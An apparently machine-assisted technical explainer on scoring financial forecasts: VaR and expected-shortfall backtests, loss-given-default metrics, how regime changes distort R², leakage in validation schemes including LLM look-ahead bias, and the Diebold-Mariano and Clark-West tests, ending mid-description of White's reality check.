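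A simulation by Fissler and colleagues shows why counting exceedances isn't enough to rank VaR models. A signal that averages zero shifts each day's expected return. Only one of two models uses the signal, but both have the correct share of exceedances, so both would be in the green zone about 89% of the time. Yet the model that ignores the signal has a VaR that is 41% higher on average, and its quantile loss is higher by the same percentage.

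A comparative backtest scores a bank's model and a standard model on the same days, then divides the average difference in their scores by its standard error. When the bank's model was the informed one, comparing VaR and ES together put it in the green zone, meaning significantly better than the standard model, in 87% of 10,000 simulated years of only 250 days each.

The comparison also lets a regulator shift the burden of proof to the bank. Under the present zones, a bank keeps its model unless the evidence shows that it is wrong. Fissler and colleagues suggest that a bank might instead have to show that its model is better than the standard one, as a drug company has to show that a new medicine works. That would give banks a reason to improve their models, but a bank with a slightly better model could need many years of data to prove it.

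A better volatility forecast doesn't guarantee a better tail forecast. In *Realized Stochastic Volatility Models with Skew-t Distributions*, Takahashi, Yamauchi and colleagues (2024) added realised volatility to models of the Dow Jones and Nikkei 225 indices. Over the main test period, this lowered the QLIKE loss of every model for both indices. For the Dow at the 1% level, however, it raised the joint VaR-ES loss of every model, and most models both with and without it failed the tests of exceedances. Allowing large falls to be more common than large rises mattered more for tail forecasts than for volatility forecasts.

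### The share of a loan lost after default

Lenders face a similar mismatch when they forecast loss given default, the share of a defaulted loan that they lose. This share tends to be very low or very high. *Loss Given Default Prediction Under Measurement-Induced Mixture Distributions* (2025) cites a 2009 study by Bellotti and Crook that found concentrations at 0%, where the borrower eventually pays everything, and at 100%, where the lender recovers nothing. The average loss may therefore match hardly any actual loan.

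In an extreme case, every defaulted loan loses either everything or nothing. Half of the loans have a 10% chance of total loss, the other half have a 40% chance, and the lender knows which are which. The best forecasts of the average loss are then 10% for the first group and 40% for the second.

| Forecast | R² | Mean absolute error | Forecast loss on the portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 40%, depending on the loan | 0.12 | 0.33 | 25% |
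| 0% for every loan | −0.33 | 0.25 | 0% |

The lender knows everything that can be known about these loans before the outcome, yet its forecasts have an R² of only 0.12. Absolute error is misleading here because it favours forecasting no loss. The median loss on every loan is zero, even though the lender will lose a quarter of its money.

Published results are consistent with a low ceiling on R² for credit loss forecasts. In 2012, Loterman and colleagues compared 24 methods on six sets of loss data from large banks and found average R² values between 4% and 43%, which left most of the variation unexplained. Nonlinear methods such as neural networks did better than linear ones.

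A low R² for single loans need not be a problem for a lender with many loans if their losses are independent. In the example, the loss on a portfolio of 1,000 independent defaulted loans would usually fall within about 1.3 percentage points of the forecast 25%. But real loans are not independent. *Loss Given Default Prediction* also cites work by Altman and colleagues, who showed in 2005 that losses after default rise in a downturn, when many lenders are selling the same kinds of collateral at once. A model can therefore have an acceptable R² in ordinary years and understate the losses on almost every loan in a downturn.

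Two-stage models handle the humps at full recovery and total loss by estimating the chance of each, and then the average loss in between. If a loan has a 50% chance of full recovery, a 20% chance of total loss and a 30% chance of a partial loss that averages 40%, the forecast loss is 0.20 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 32%. This forecast of the mean may be no better than a simple regression's, so R² may not improve. But the lender also learns that the chance of a total loss is 20%, which matters if the loan is large. To measure that benefit, the lender has to score the probabilities as well as the mean forecast.

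The losses that credit forecasts are tested against may themselves be estimates. A lender can spend years collecting on a defaulted loan, and *Improving Realized LGD Approximation* (2024) addresses how to estimate the realized loss when some of the payment records are missing. An R² calculated from such estimates partly measures how closely one model agrees with another.

### Loss functions based on capital

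R² for forecasts of the loss share, the fraction of the exposure lost in default, gives a $10 million loan and a $100,000 loan the same weight. If the loans are otherwise identical, the same forecast error changes the bank's required capital 100 times as much for the larger loan, because the regulatory formula for credit risk multiplies the loss share by the exposure and by a factor that depends on the default probability and the loan's maturity. A loss share forecast that is 10% too low therefore makes the capital for that loan 10% too low.

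*Loss functions for Loss Given Default model comparison* (Hurlin, Leymarie and Patin, 2018) therefore measures errors in capital instead of loss shares. Suppose the factor is 0.15 for both loans and two models underestimate the loss share.

| | Error on the $10 million loan | Error on the $100,000 loan | RMSE of the loss share | Capital shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 | $150,000 |
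| Model B | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.14 | $33,000 |

Model A has half the RMSE and more than four times the shortfall. Hurlin and colleagues compared six models on almost 10,000 defaulted credits and showed that ranking the models by capital can give a different order from ranking them by errors in the loss share alone.

The best forecast for each loan is still the mean after weighting by exposure and maturity, because the bank knows both before it makes the forecast. Hurlin and colleagues also propose asymmetric versions that count only the errors that leave capital too low. These suit a supervisor who cares about shortfalls, but they have the same fault as Lopez's penalty for exceedances, since a model that forecasts a 100% loss on every loan gets a perfect score. A bank using one to choose a model would need a second measure, such as the average forecast minus the average loss, to detect that it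 was holding far too much capital.

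## What changes of market regime do to the scores

When a market moves into a new regime, a model's scores can change for two reasons. The target may become more or less variable, which changes R² even if the model's errors stay the same size. The relationships the model learned may also stop holding, which makes its forecasts worse. A single score for the whole test period combines both effects.

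### A higher R² with larger errors

Suppose a model forecasts the daily volatility of a share index, in percent, and the test contains as many calm days as crisis days.

| | Calm days | Crisis days | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average volatility | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Standard deviation of volatility | 0.5 | 2 | 2.09 |
| RMSE | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| Forecasts within 0.5 of the outcome | 79% | 32% | 56% |
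| R² | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

If a crisis raises the standard deviation of a model's errors from 0.4 to 1.2 and that of the target from 0.5 to 2, R² rises from 1 − 0.4²/0.5² = 0.36 to 1 − 1.2²/2² = 0.64. R² rises because the errors triple while the target's standard deviation quadruples. The share of forecasts within 0.5 of the outcome falls from 79% to 32%, assuming that the errors are normally distributed. One could therefore truthfully say that the model got better or much worse in the crisis, depending on the measure.

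The reverse happens when the crisis ends. R² drops from 0.64 to 0.36 while the errors shrink by two thirds, so a risk committee that watched only R² could conclude that the forecasts had got worse.

For all days together, R² is 0.82, higher than in either regime:

1. The mean squared error is the average of 0.16 and 1.44, which is 0.80.
2. The variance within the regimes is the average of 0.25 and 4, which is 2.125.
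3. Each regime's average is 1.5 away from the overall average of 2.5, which adds a variance of 1.5² = 2.25.
4. R² is 1 − 0.80/(2.125 + 2.25) = 0.82.

As with the pooled secured and unsecured loans earlier, the pooled R² gives the model credit for separating the two groups, here calm and crisis days. A forecast of 1 on every calm day and 4 on every crisis day would have an R² of 0.51, although it doesn't distinguish one crisis day from another. Measured against that forecast, the model's R² is 0.62.

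A model deserves credit for recognising the crisis early, but anyone could usually have done so from the previous week's prices. A benchmark based on recent volatility is therefore fairer than the overall average.

A few crisis days can raise R² a lot. If one day in 100 is a crisis day, R² is 0.54, compared with 0.36 for calm days alone, while the RMSE rises only from 0.40 to 0.42. Two vendors with equally good models could report very different R² values if only one of their test periods included a bad week.

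Hydrologists have the same problem when they grade river flow forecasts with the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, which has the same formula as R². Klotz, Gauch and colleagues (2024), in *The divide and measure nonconformity*, show that the score for a whole data set can be higher than the best score among its parts, as in the table. It can never be lower than the worst, because the outcomes in each part, taken together, are at least as close to that part's own average as to the overall one.

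If the benchmark is the same fixed number in every period, such as zero, the overall R² is a weighted average of the scores for each period, so it lies between them. Each period's weight is its share of the benchmark's total squared error, so turbulent periods dominate. In the example, a benchmark of zero would give the crisis days 94% of the weight.

### Breaks that matter and breaks that don't

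The parameters of a model, such as the slope of a regression, can drift slowly, break suddenly or hold only for short spells. Rossi points out in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that breaks in a model's parameters are neither necessary nor sufficient for its forecasting ability to change. Rossi therefore recommends testing the forecasts instead of the parameters.

R² can change between market regimes even if the link between predictor and return stays the same. Suppose the forecasts of an index's daily return have a standard deviation of 0.1%, and the part of the return that nobody can forecast has a standard deviation of 1%. R² is then about 1%. If turbulence raises the second standard deviation to 4%, R² falls to 0.06%. A more variable target raises R² only if the model can forecast enough of the extra variation.

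A change of regime does not always make forecasts worse. If the slope on interest rates changes while rates hardly move, the forecasts are about as good as before.

A third reason a model can fail is that its inputs move to values that were rare in the training data. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates this from changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. A credit model trained only on unemployment between 4% and 6% has to extrapolate to predict how many borrowers default at 12%, even if the true relationship never changed. According to the paper, this problem is worse for models with many inputs, because new combinations of values are more likely.

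### How one year can decide an average

Shin (2026), in *The Cost of a Free Lunch*, studies the gap between the interest rate implied by the prices of options on US share indices and the rate on overnight interest rate swaps. The gap is typically about 0.37 percentage points. Shin's regression explains it with volatility, interest rates, the cost of trading options and an index of financial conditions.

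To see whether the regression depends on particular years, Shin leaves out each year from 2016 to 2025 in turn, fits the regression to the other nine and scores it on the year left out. The ten scores for options on the S&P 500 can be summarised in several ways.

| Summary | R² |
|---|---|
| Average of the ten years | 0.049 |
| Median of the ten years | 0.187 |
| Average without 2020 | 0.236 |
| All days pooled | 0.212 |

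R² was positive in nine of the ten years and −1.634 in 2020, when the pandemic began. Because R² can't go above 1 but can fall without limit, one very bad year can outweigh nine positive ones in a simple average.

The errors in 2020 were less extreme than the R². Shin's average RMSE is 13.9 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) with 2020 and 13.3 without it, which implies about 20 in 2020, or about 50% higher than in other years. If Shin measured R² against each year's own average, the gap had a standard deviation of only about 12 basis points in 2020, so a model that got the level badly wrong would score far below zero.

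Shin, too, interprets the failure as a problem with the level of the forecasts in certain regimes. Each effect had the same direction whichever year was left out.

The average without 2020 describes an ordinary year, so it is the wrong figure for a trader who needs enough cash to survive the worst one. In Shin's theory, the gap exists because traders need cash to survive bad spells.

Shin also warns that this is not a test of real-time forecasting, because the regression scored on 2020 was also fitted to data from 2021–2025. With less than ten years of data, a test in strict time order would have left very few years to score.

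### How much history to use

An analyst who suspects that the market has changed can fit the model to recent data only, but a short history is noisy. Using a longer one reduces the noise but may include data from an outdated regime. Capponi and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a model's error can exceed that of the best possible forecast. The limit has three parts: the error from using too simple a model, the noise from having too little data, and a penalty for how much the market has changed since the oldest data in use.

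In one example, the noise for a simple linear model is roughly 1/k and the error from old data is roughly kη, where k is the number of periods used and η is how much the relationship drifts in each period. The sum is smallest when k = 1/√η, which is about 100 periods if η is 0.0001 and about 10 if the drift is 100 times as fast. Flexible models need more data to reduce their noise, so drift harms their forecasts more.

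The right length is unknown in advance, so Capponi and colleagues let the data choose it:

1. Each month, fit linear models and random forests to histories of different lengths, from one month to all the data. Keep a fifth of the past trading days out of the fitting.
2. Take two of the fitted models and average the difference in their squared errors on the days kept out. Do this for the last month, the last two months and so on.
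3. For each look-back period, estimate how noisy the average is. Also check how far it disagrees with the averages for shorter periods, beyond what noise can explain. A disagreement suggests that the older data are out of date.
4. Pick the better model using the period with the smallest total of noise and disagreement.
5. Repeat with other pairs until one model remains, and use it to forecast.

They tested this on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from January 1990 to November 2016, with 129 predictors and zero as the benchmark. The other methods in the table, except for the regime-switching model, choose among the same models using a fixed look-back period. The regime-switching model assumes that the market is always in one of two hidden states, each with its own linear equation.

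| Method | 1990–2016 | Gulf War recession | 2001 recession | Financial crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive look-back | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Regime-switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

Capponi and colleagues report a 14% gain in R² over the best fixed period, from 0.043 to 0.049. This reduces the typical error by only about 0.3%.

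The shortest fixed period did best only in the first recession. The 128-month period was the best fixed choice in 2001, and using all the data was best in the financial crisis. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a longer history steadies the comparison because crisis data are so noisy, and that it may also contain an earlier crisis that resembles the current one.

The Gulf War column is weaker evidence than it looks. The data start in September 1987, so only 33 months of history were available in June 1990. The 128-month period and the full history therefore covered the same months and have identical scores. The 32-month period was only one to five months shorter. The difference between 0.009 and −0.031 comes from dropping those oldest months, which for most of the recession included the crash of October 1987.

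The shortage of data also explains much of the −0.441 score. With 129 predictors and two states, the regime-switching model has about 260 coefficients to estimate from about 700 trading days. Capponi and colleagues give the small sample as a possible reason for the score. It reflects the problem of fitting a large model to a short history more than how returns behaved in 1990.

A model with explicit regimes can underperform even when it has enough data. In *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns*, Brou and Luger (2026) forecast monthly S&P 500 returns with one to eight predictors, using 400 months for the first fit and 487 for the test. Formal comparisons ruled out their two-state model more often than they ruled out models that forecast the sign and size of each return separately.

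### Pockets of predictability

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann argued in *Pockets of Predictability* (2021; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2023) that US share returns are forecastable only in short spells, or "pockets", separated by long periods with no predictability.

Their method first forecasts the next day's market return from one predictor, such as the term spread (the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates), using a regression that gives more weight to recent data. A second regression predicts whether this forecast will be more accurate than the past average, based on how their squared errors have recently compared. If so, the day belongs to a pocket.

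With the term spread, they found seven pockets in 63 years, each lasting between four months and two years and together making up 15% of the period. The forecasts were not significantly better than the past average over the full period, and they were worse outside the pockets. Yet an investor who combined the forecasts from several predictors and used them only in pockets would have earned more than 6% a year beyond what their market exposure explained.

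*Pockets of Predictability* (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2024), a replication that shares its main title with the original paper, found that the original code did not do what the paper described. One regression used data from both before and after each day, so future information leaked into the results. Correcting the error invalidated most of the original paper's conclusions.

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) admitted the mistake in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*. Someone had compiled an old version of a function under a name that suggested it was the right one. The three replied that the return forecasts were unaffected and that only the step that identifies the pockets had used future data.

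Selecting years by their scores is enough to create a false result. Suppose a model is exactly as good as its benchmark, and an analyst scores it in each of 63 years and calls the years when it beat the benchmark "pockets". About half of the years would qualify. If the analyst then tested the model on those years as if they had been chosen beforehand, its advantage would typically be about 4.5 standard errors above zero, by luck alone.

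With the error corrected, the original method found many more pockets, some only a day long, and the evidence of predictability often disappeared. Farmer and colleagues then proposed pulling every forecast towards zero, with a two-thirds weight on zero, and requiring a pocket to last at least 21 trading days. With these changes, the term spread had 20 pockets covering 27% of the period. The table shows the R² of regressions fitted separately to the days inside and outside the pockets.

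| Predictor | All days | Inside pockets | Outside pockets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to prices | 0.005% | 0.099% | −0.006% |
| Term spread | 0.041% | 0.083% | 0.013% |

An R² of 0.099% on daily returns is useful because it corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 for a trader who sizes each bet by the forecast. But these are in-sample scores, which are usually too high. For a third predictor, the short-term interest rate, returns seemed easier to forecast outside the pockets than inside.

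Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, then tested how much the repair depended on small choices by running all 19,440 combinations of nine decisions in the method. For one strategy, the repaired method earned 4.51% a year more than its market exposure explained. Pulling the forecasts towards the past average instead of zero reduced this to 1.05%. Putting back a time trend that Farmer and colleagues had dropped as unimportant reduced it to 1.65%.

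Most of the 19,440 versions did not forecast significantly better than the past average, and the results were weaker after 1990. Between 1990 and 2016, a trading cost of 0.05% lowered the strategies' Sharpe ratios to or below that of holding the market.

The dispute shows that an R² for the periods when a model worked is of little use unless someone could have identified those periods at the time. It doesn't settle whether predictability comes and goes.

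### Rolling scores and the fluctuation test

A rolling loss plot is a simple way to see whether a model's performance has changed. It shows the benchmark's daily loss minus the model's, averaged over a window such as the last 250 days. When the line is above zero, the model has done better than the benchmark over that window.

Such a line always wanders, even if nothing has changed. Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, developed the fluctuation test to tell real changes from noise:

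1. Calculate the difference in loss for every day in the test period.
2. Choose a window, such as half of the test period.
3. For each position of the window, multiply the average difference by the square root of the number of days in the window. Divide by the standard deviation of the differences over the whole test period, adjusted if they are correlated from day to day.
4. Take the largest result, ignoring the sign, and compare it with a critical value.

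The critical value at the 5% level is about 2.8 if the window is half the test period and about 3.4 if it is a tenth. Both are higher than the usual 1.96 because the test covers many windows, and one of them may be extreme by chance.

Suppose the test period has 500 days and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 1. The model is ahead by an average of 0.2 a day for the first 250 days and behind by 0.2 for the rest. The overall average is zero, so an ordinary comparison would show no difference between the model and the benchmark. The fluctuation test statistic would be about 3.1 for the first half and −3.1 for the second, both beyond the critical value.

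Giacomini and Rossi also proposed a one-time reversal test, which looks for a single permanent switch in which model is better. *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (2007), an earlier version of their paper, explains that both tests can use any loss function, so a bank could apply them to QLIKE for volatility or quantile loss for VaR.

The fluctuation test is poor at detecting short crises, which are the episodes risk managers worry about. Suppose the model in the example matches the benchmark except during a 50-day crisis, when it is behind by 0.4 a day. With a 50-day window, the statistic would be about 2.8 in size, below the critical value of 3.4. With a 250-day window, it would be about 1.3. The test would usually miss the crisis.

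The result also depends on the window the analyst chooses. In Krueger's version of the test for the statistics language R, the window can be anything from 10% to 90% of the test period. Trying them all and reporting the most striking result would undermine the test. Differences in loss are also usually larger in a crisis, but the test divides by one standard deviation for the whole period, so a lucky or unlucky week in a crisis can look like a change in skill.

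In *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, Martins and Perron (2015) suggest applying standard tests for structural breaks to the average difference in loss between two models. These tests detect changes in that average, so they would not detect that one model was worse than the other by the same amount throughout.

### Regimes named with hindsight

Splitting the scores by regime requires someone to decide when each regime began and ended. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates US recessions, announced in December 2008 that a recession had started in December 2007. Farmer and colleagues note in their reply that investors can't base a forecast on being in a recession if they will only learn of it months later. A score for recessions therefore measures how a model performed during them, but not what a user could have gained by switching models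 when a recession began.

Researchers also have some choice in how they date a regime. Capponi and colleagues date the Gulf War recession from June to October 1990, while the National Bureau of Economic Research dates it from July 1990 to March 1991. Their window ends in the month when share prices hit bottom, so it leaves out the recovery that followed. Researchers should choose the dates before they see the scores.

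Crises are also short, so scores for them are imprecise. If a well-scaled forecast has a small true R² and the outcomes are independent, the standard error of the measured R² over n outcomes is about 2√(R²/n). For a true R² of 0.049 and the five months of the Gulf War recession, the standard error is about 0.20 if the 17 industries move identically, which leaves five independent outcomes, and about 0.05 if the industries and months are all independent, which gives 85. The actual standard error is between these values, and the scores of the adaptive and fixed methods in that recession differed by at most 0.06.

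Chance affects two models' scores in much the same way when they are tested on the same months, so the difference between the scores is more reliable than either score. But a gap as small as 0.125 versus 0.123 in 2001 is not evidence that one method is better.

A developer can hold out a stress period, such as 2008, fit the model to the other years and report the error in that period alone. This is the most direct check of how a model performs in a crisis that wasn't in its training data. The error should be in the target's own units, because a bank needs to know how far off the forecast loss was. However, the developer knows what happened in 2008 and may have chosen the inputs, such as credit spreads, for that reason. A model that passes may also work only in another banking crisis, and other crises have different causes, such as the oil shock in 1990 and the pandemic in 2020.

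Testing on more crises would help, but there aren't many. A method that is no better than its rival would win in three recessions out of three one time in eight. Five wins out of five would be needed to bring that chance below 5%. The five US recessions before 2021 go back to 1981, when interest rates were above 10% and many of today's derivatives didn't exist, so the oldest results may not apply to today's market.

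## Backtesting and the tests that go with it

A backtest scores forecasts on past data as if someone had made them at the time. How faithfully it does so depends on which days the model learns from and which days it forecasts. That choice can change the same model's R² on the same data from near 0.9 to far below zero.

### Ways to split one timeline

Suppose a model forecasts the sum of an index's squared daily returns over the next 20 trading days, and an analyst has 100 such forecasts, made on consecutive trading days. The forecast on day 1 covers days 2 to 21, the forecast on day 2 covers days 3 to 22, and the last one, on day 100, covers days 101 to 120, so the periods covered by consecutive forecasts share 19 of their 20 days.

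A random split might put 80% of the forecasts in the training data and 20% in the test data. About 96% of the test days then have a neighbouring day in the training data, so the training data already contain most of the returns the model has to forecast. If the index's volatility never changes and its daily returns are independent, no model can beat a forecast of the average. Yet a model that copied the target of the nearest training day would have an R² of almost 0.9 on the test data and about −1 on new data.

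A flexible model can do this copying without the developer noticing. One slow-moving input, such as the level of the index, is enough, because its values on neighbouring days are similar. Liu's random split of the trade-finance data would leak in the same way if the targets overlap.

K-fold cross-validation divides the data into k parts and tests the model on each part in turn, after training it on the others. If the parts are chosen at random, they leak as much as a random split does. In the blocked version, each part is an unbroken stretch of time. With five blocks of 20 days, the third test covers days 41–60, and the model trains on days 1–40 and 61–100. The targets for days 22–40 and 61–79 overlap those of the test days, so 38 of the 80 training days still leak.

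Purging removes those 38 days. An embargo removes a few more after the test block, because inputs can leak too. If one input is the average volatility of the past 20 days, its value on day 80 covers days 61–80, which are part of the test targets. A five-day embargo drops days 80–84. Removing every overlap in this input would take a 20-day embargo, but inputs usually leak less than targets do, so analysts tend to use a shorter one.

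Even after purging, the model that forecasts on day 41 has trained on days 85–100. Forward validation trains only on past data. On day 61, the latest finished target is from day 41, so the model can train on days 1–41. A backtest that also trains on days 42–60 leaks, because those days' outcomes were not yet known on day 61. An expanding window keeps all the earlier data as the test moves forward, while a rolling window drops the oldest.

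| Scheme | Training days | Test days | Training targets that overlap test targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 80 at random | 20 at random | Almost all |
| Blocked cross-validation, third block | 1–40 and 61–100 | 41–60 | 38 of 80 |
| The same with purging | 1–21 and 80–100 | 41–60 | None |
| The same with purging and a five-day embargo | 1–21 and 85–100 | 41–60 | None |
| Expanding window | 1–41, then 1–61 | 61–80, then 81–100 | None |
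| Rolling window | 1–41, then 21–61 | 61–80, then 81–100 | None |

A correct split between training and test periods doesn't stop future information from leaking in through the data. Rescaling an input with the highest value of the whole series gives the model information about how high the series will go. Statistical offices revise GDP for years, so a backtest on today's figures uses numbers that nobody had at the time. A backtest on today's index members leaves out companies that have since gone bankrupt.

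The overlap also reduces the effective sample size, because the 100 forecasts contain at most five separate 20-day periods.

### Eight validation schemes under drift

Forward validation wastes data, since the earliest days never serve as a test and the first models train on very little. Cross-validation uses every day for both, which is an advantage if the market's behaviour doesn't change. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, measured how much drift it takes to cancel that advantage:

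1. Generate a series of 10,000 values in which each value depends on up to five earlier ones. Keep the relationship fixed or let it drift.
2. Fit a model to the first 80% of the series and measure its error on the last 20%. This is the error that a user would have experienced.
3. Estimate that error from the first 80% alone, using each of eight validation schemes.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and compare the estimates with the actual errors.

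The table shows the typical gap between the estimated and actual R² for a linear regression. In the rolling-origin scheme, the model trains on all data up to a given date and is tested on all data after it. As the date moves forward, the most recent data appear in several test sets.

| Scheme | No drift | Relationship fades by 10% | Relationship jumps | Average level jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
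| Test on the last 10% | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.104 |
| Test on the last 30% | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.128 |
| Random cross-validation | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.134 | 0.161 |
| Blocked cross-validation | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Blocked, with gaps at the edges | 0.018 | 0.041 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Rolling origin | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.124 |
| Rolling window | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.112 | 0.106 |
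| Expanding window | 0.019 | 0.031 | 0.112 | 0.105 |

Random cross-validation is among the best schemes when nothing changes and the worst in every other column. When the relationship faded, it overstated R² by 0.032 on average, compared with 0.015 for rolling origin. The targets were one step ahead and didn't overlap, so drift alone caused the difference. With overlapping 20-day targets, random cross-validation would do much worse.

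The best testing scheme depends on the data. When the relationship faded by more than about 18%, testing on the last 10% of the data gave the best estimates, because only the latest data still resembled the future. When the relationship moved in cycles, cross-validation gave the best estimates, because old conditions came back. Cross-validation also did better on series shorter than about 2,000 values, where the models needed as much training data as possible. A lender with 20 annual default rates may therefore have a good reason to use it.

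Schnaubelt repeated the comparison on the daily returns of S&P 500 companies from 1990 to 2015. The models predicted whether a share would do better than the median share that day. For a random forest, random cross-validation overstated the accuracy by 0.89 percentage points on average, while rolling-origin validation overstated it by 0.17. Models for this task typically have an accuracy of about 54%, so 0.89 points is more than a fifth of their advantage over guessing. Drift may not be the only cause, because random folds can put one bank share in the training data and another from the same day in the validation data, and bank shares tend to move together.

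### Models that have read about the test period

Splitting the data by date doesn't make a backtest reliable if the model's training data covered the test period. The training data of a large language model trained in 2024 may include text about how shares moved in 2018–2020. Even if an analyst gives the model only the news available in March 2020, it may predict the crash by recalling that text.

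*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* describes a test for this. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) uses a regression of this form:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × K + d × (forecast × K) + error

K measures how likely the language model is to know the outcome already. If d is positive, the forecasts work better on events that the model probably remembers. For example, if b is 0.2 and d is 0.5, a forecast return that is 1 point higher goes with an actual return that is 0.2 points higher when K is 0, and 0.7 points higher when K is 1. For Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, K fell sharply in the year after its training data ended in December 2023, and d was statistically zero from then on. We would expect this if the model had been relying on memory, although a short sample can also make a real effect look like zero.

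A second approach tries to remove the memories. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, look for a prompt that makes a language model draw on what it remembers about past prices. They then reduce the effect of those memories on the answer by an amount that depends on the company and the date. They tested five language models on shares of five very large companies. For the model with the largest average correction, profits in the remembered period fell by 67.1%. In 2025, after the training data ended, the average Sharpe ratios of the three larger models changed by no more than 0.10, so the method seems to remove memory without removing skill. Very large companies get the most press coverage, so models probably remember less about smaller ones.

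A language model's memory of its training period doesn't always improve its backtest results. Glasserman and Lin, whose study *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) describes as the first systematic one of the problem, removed company names from news headlines. Trading on the anonymous headlines did better during the training period, which they attribute to the model's general knowledge of a company distracting it from the news. *MemGuard-Alpha* also cites a testing framework, FINSABER, under which much of the excess return from language models vanished after corrections for look-ahead and for companies that had dropped out of the data. DatedGPT, by Yan and Tang, avoids look-ahead by training only on text from before a given date.

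Time series foundation models have the same weakness if their training data include the series used to test them. For either kind of model, the safest test uses only dates after the training data end. With a recent model, that may leave only a few months of data for testing.

### How good luck can look

A directional accuracy of 55% measured over 250 days has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/250), or 3.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about 6 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 61%. An analyst needs about 600 days of forecasts to have an 80% chance of telling a 55% model from a coin flip.

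This assumes that the developer tried only one model. If the developer tried many and reported the best, luck alone produces high scores. The table shows the average score of the best model when each model's forecasts for 250 days are coin flips.

| Models tried | Average accuracy of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 20 | 56% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 60% |

If 20 forecasters guess by flipping coins, the chance that at least one reaches 55% accuracy is about 69%. A developer who tests five sets of inputs with four window lengths has already run 20 trials. Similar models tend to be right on the same days, so 20 variants of one model are equivalent to more than one independent trial but fewer than 20.

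### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test of whether one forecast is better than another in 1995. It works with any loss function. For each day, subtract the model's loss from the benchmark's to get a difference d. If d̄ is the average difference over n forecasts and h is the forecast horizon in days, the statistic is:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

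Here γ₀ is the variance of the daily differences, and γₖ is the covariance between differences k days apart. If the two forecasts are equally good, DM should be between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test applies the same idea to a moving window.

Suppose the loss differences have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0.2 over 250 days. For one-day forecasts with independent differences, DM is 0.2/0.063 = 3.2, which is strong evidence that the model is better. For 20-day forecasts made every day, the targets overlap, so the differences are correlated. If their correlation falls in a straight line from 0.95 for neighbouring days to zero at 20 days, V is 20 times as large and DM is only 0.7. Leaving out the covariances would incorrectly give 3.2 in this case too.

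The test is unreliable when the horizon is long compared with the sample, because many covariances must then be estimated from little data. The estimate of V can even be negative. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold suggested in 1997 multiplying DM by √((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n)/n), which is 0.92 in this example, and using the slightly wider t-distribution. A single crisis can also dominate d̄ and V, especially with squared error.

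### Clark-West for nested models

The Diebold-Mariano test also fails when the benchmark is nested in the model, meaning that setting some of the model's coefficients to zero gives the benchmark. For instance, a regression of returns on the interest rate reduces to the past average when the slope is zero. If the true slope is zero, the larger model's forecasts differ from the benchmark's only by estimation noise. That noise raises the larger model's squared error, so it tends to forecast worse than the benchmark even though both models describe returns equally well.

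Clark and West proposed a correction in 2007. With benchmark forecast ŷ₁ and larger-model forecast ŷ₂, compute for each day:

f = (y − ŷ₁)² − [(y − ŷ₂)² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

The Clark–West test compares a benchmark forecast ŷ₁ with the forecast ŷ₂ of a larger model that contains the benchmark as a special case. For each period, it computes f = (y − ŷ₁)² − (y − ŷ₂)² + (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)², where y is the outcome and the last term adjusts for the noise that estimating extra parameters adds to the larger model's squared error. The test statistic is the average of f divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.645 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level in a one-sided test. Expanding the squares gives f = 2(y − ŷ₁)(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁), so the test measures whether the larger model departs from the benchmark in the direction of the benchmark's errors.

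Suppose that over 4,000 days the benchmark's mean squared error is 1.000, the larger model's is 1.004, and the average squared gap between their forecasts is 0.010. The model's R² against the benchmark is then −0.4%. The average of f is 1.000 − (1.004 − 0.010) = 0.006, with a standard error of about 0.003, which gives a statistic of 1.9. The model passes the test even though it had a higher mean squared error than the benchmark.

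Both results can hold because the model's inputs contain some information, but its forecasts move too far from the benchmark. If they had moved 30% as far, R² would have been about 0.09%. A vendor who quotes a significant Clark-West result has therefore shown that a good forecast could be made from those inputs, but not that the forecasts for sale are good. The Clark-West test needs the same adjustment for overlapping targets as the Diebold-Mariano test, and its critical value is only approximate.

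### Choosing among many models

White's reality check, published in 2000, tests whether the best of many models beats a benchmark after allowing for the search:

1. For each model m, calculate f̄ₘ, the average of the benchmark's loss minus the model's loss over n days.
2. Find the largest gain, T = max √n × f̄ₘ.
3. Resample the days in blocks, using the same days for every model, and calculate each model's new average, f̄ₘ*.
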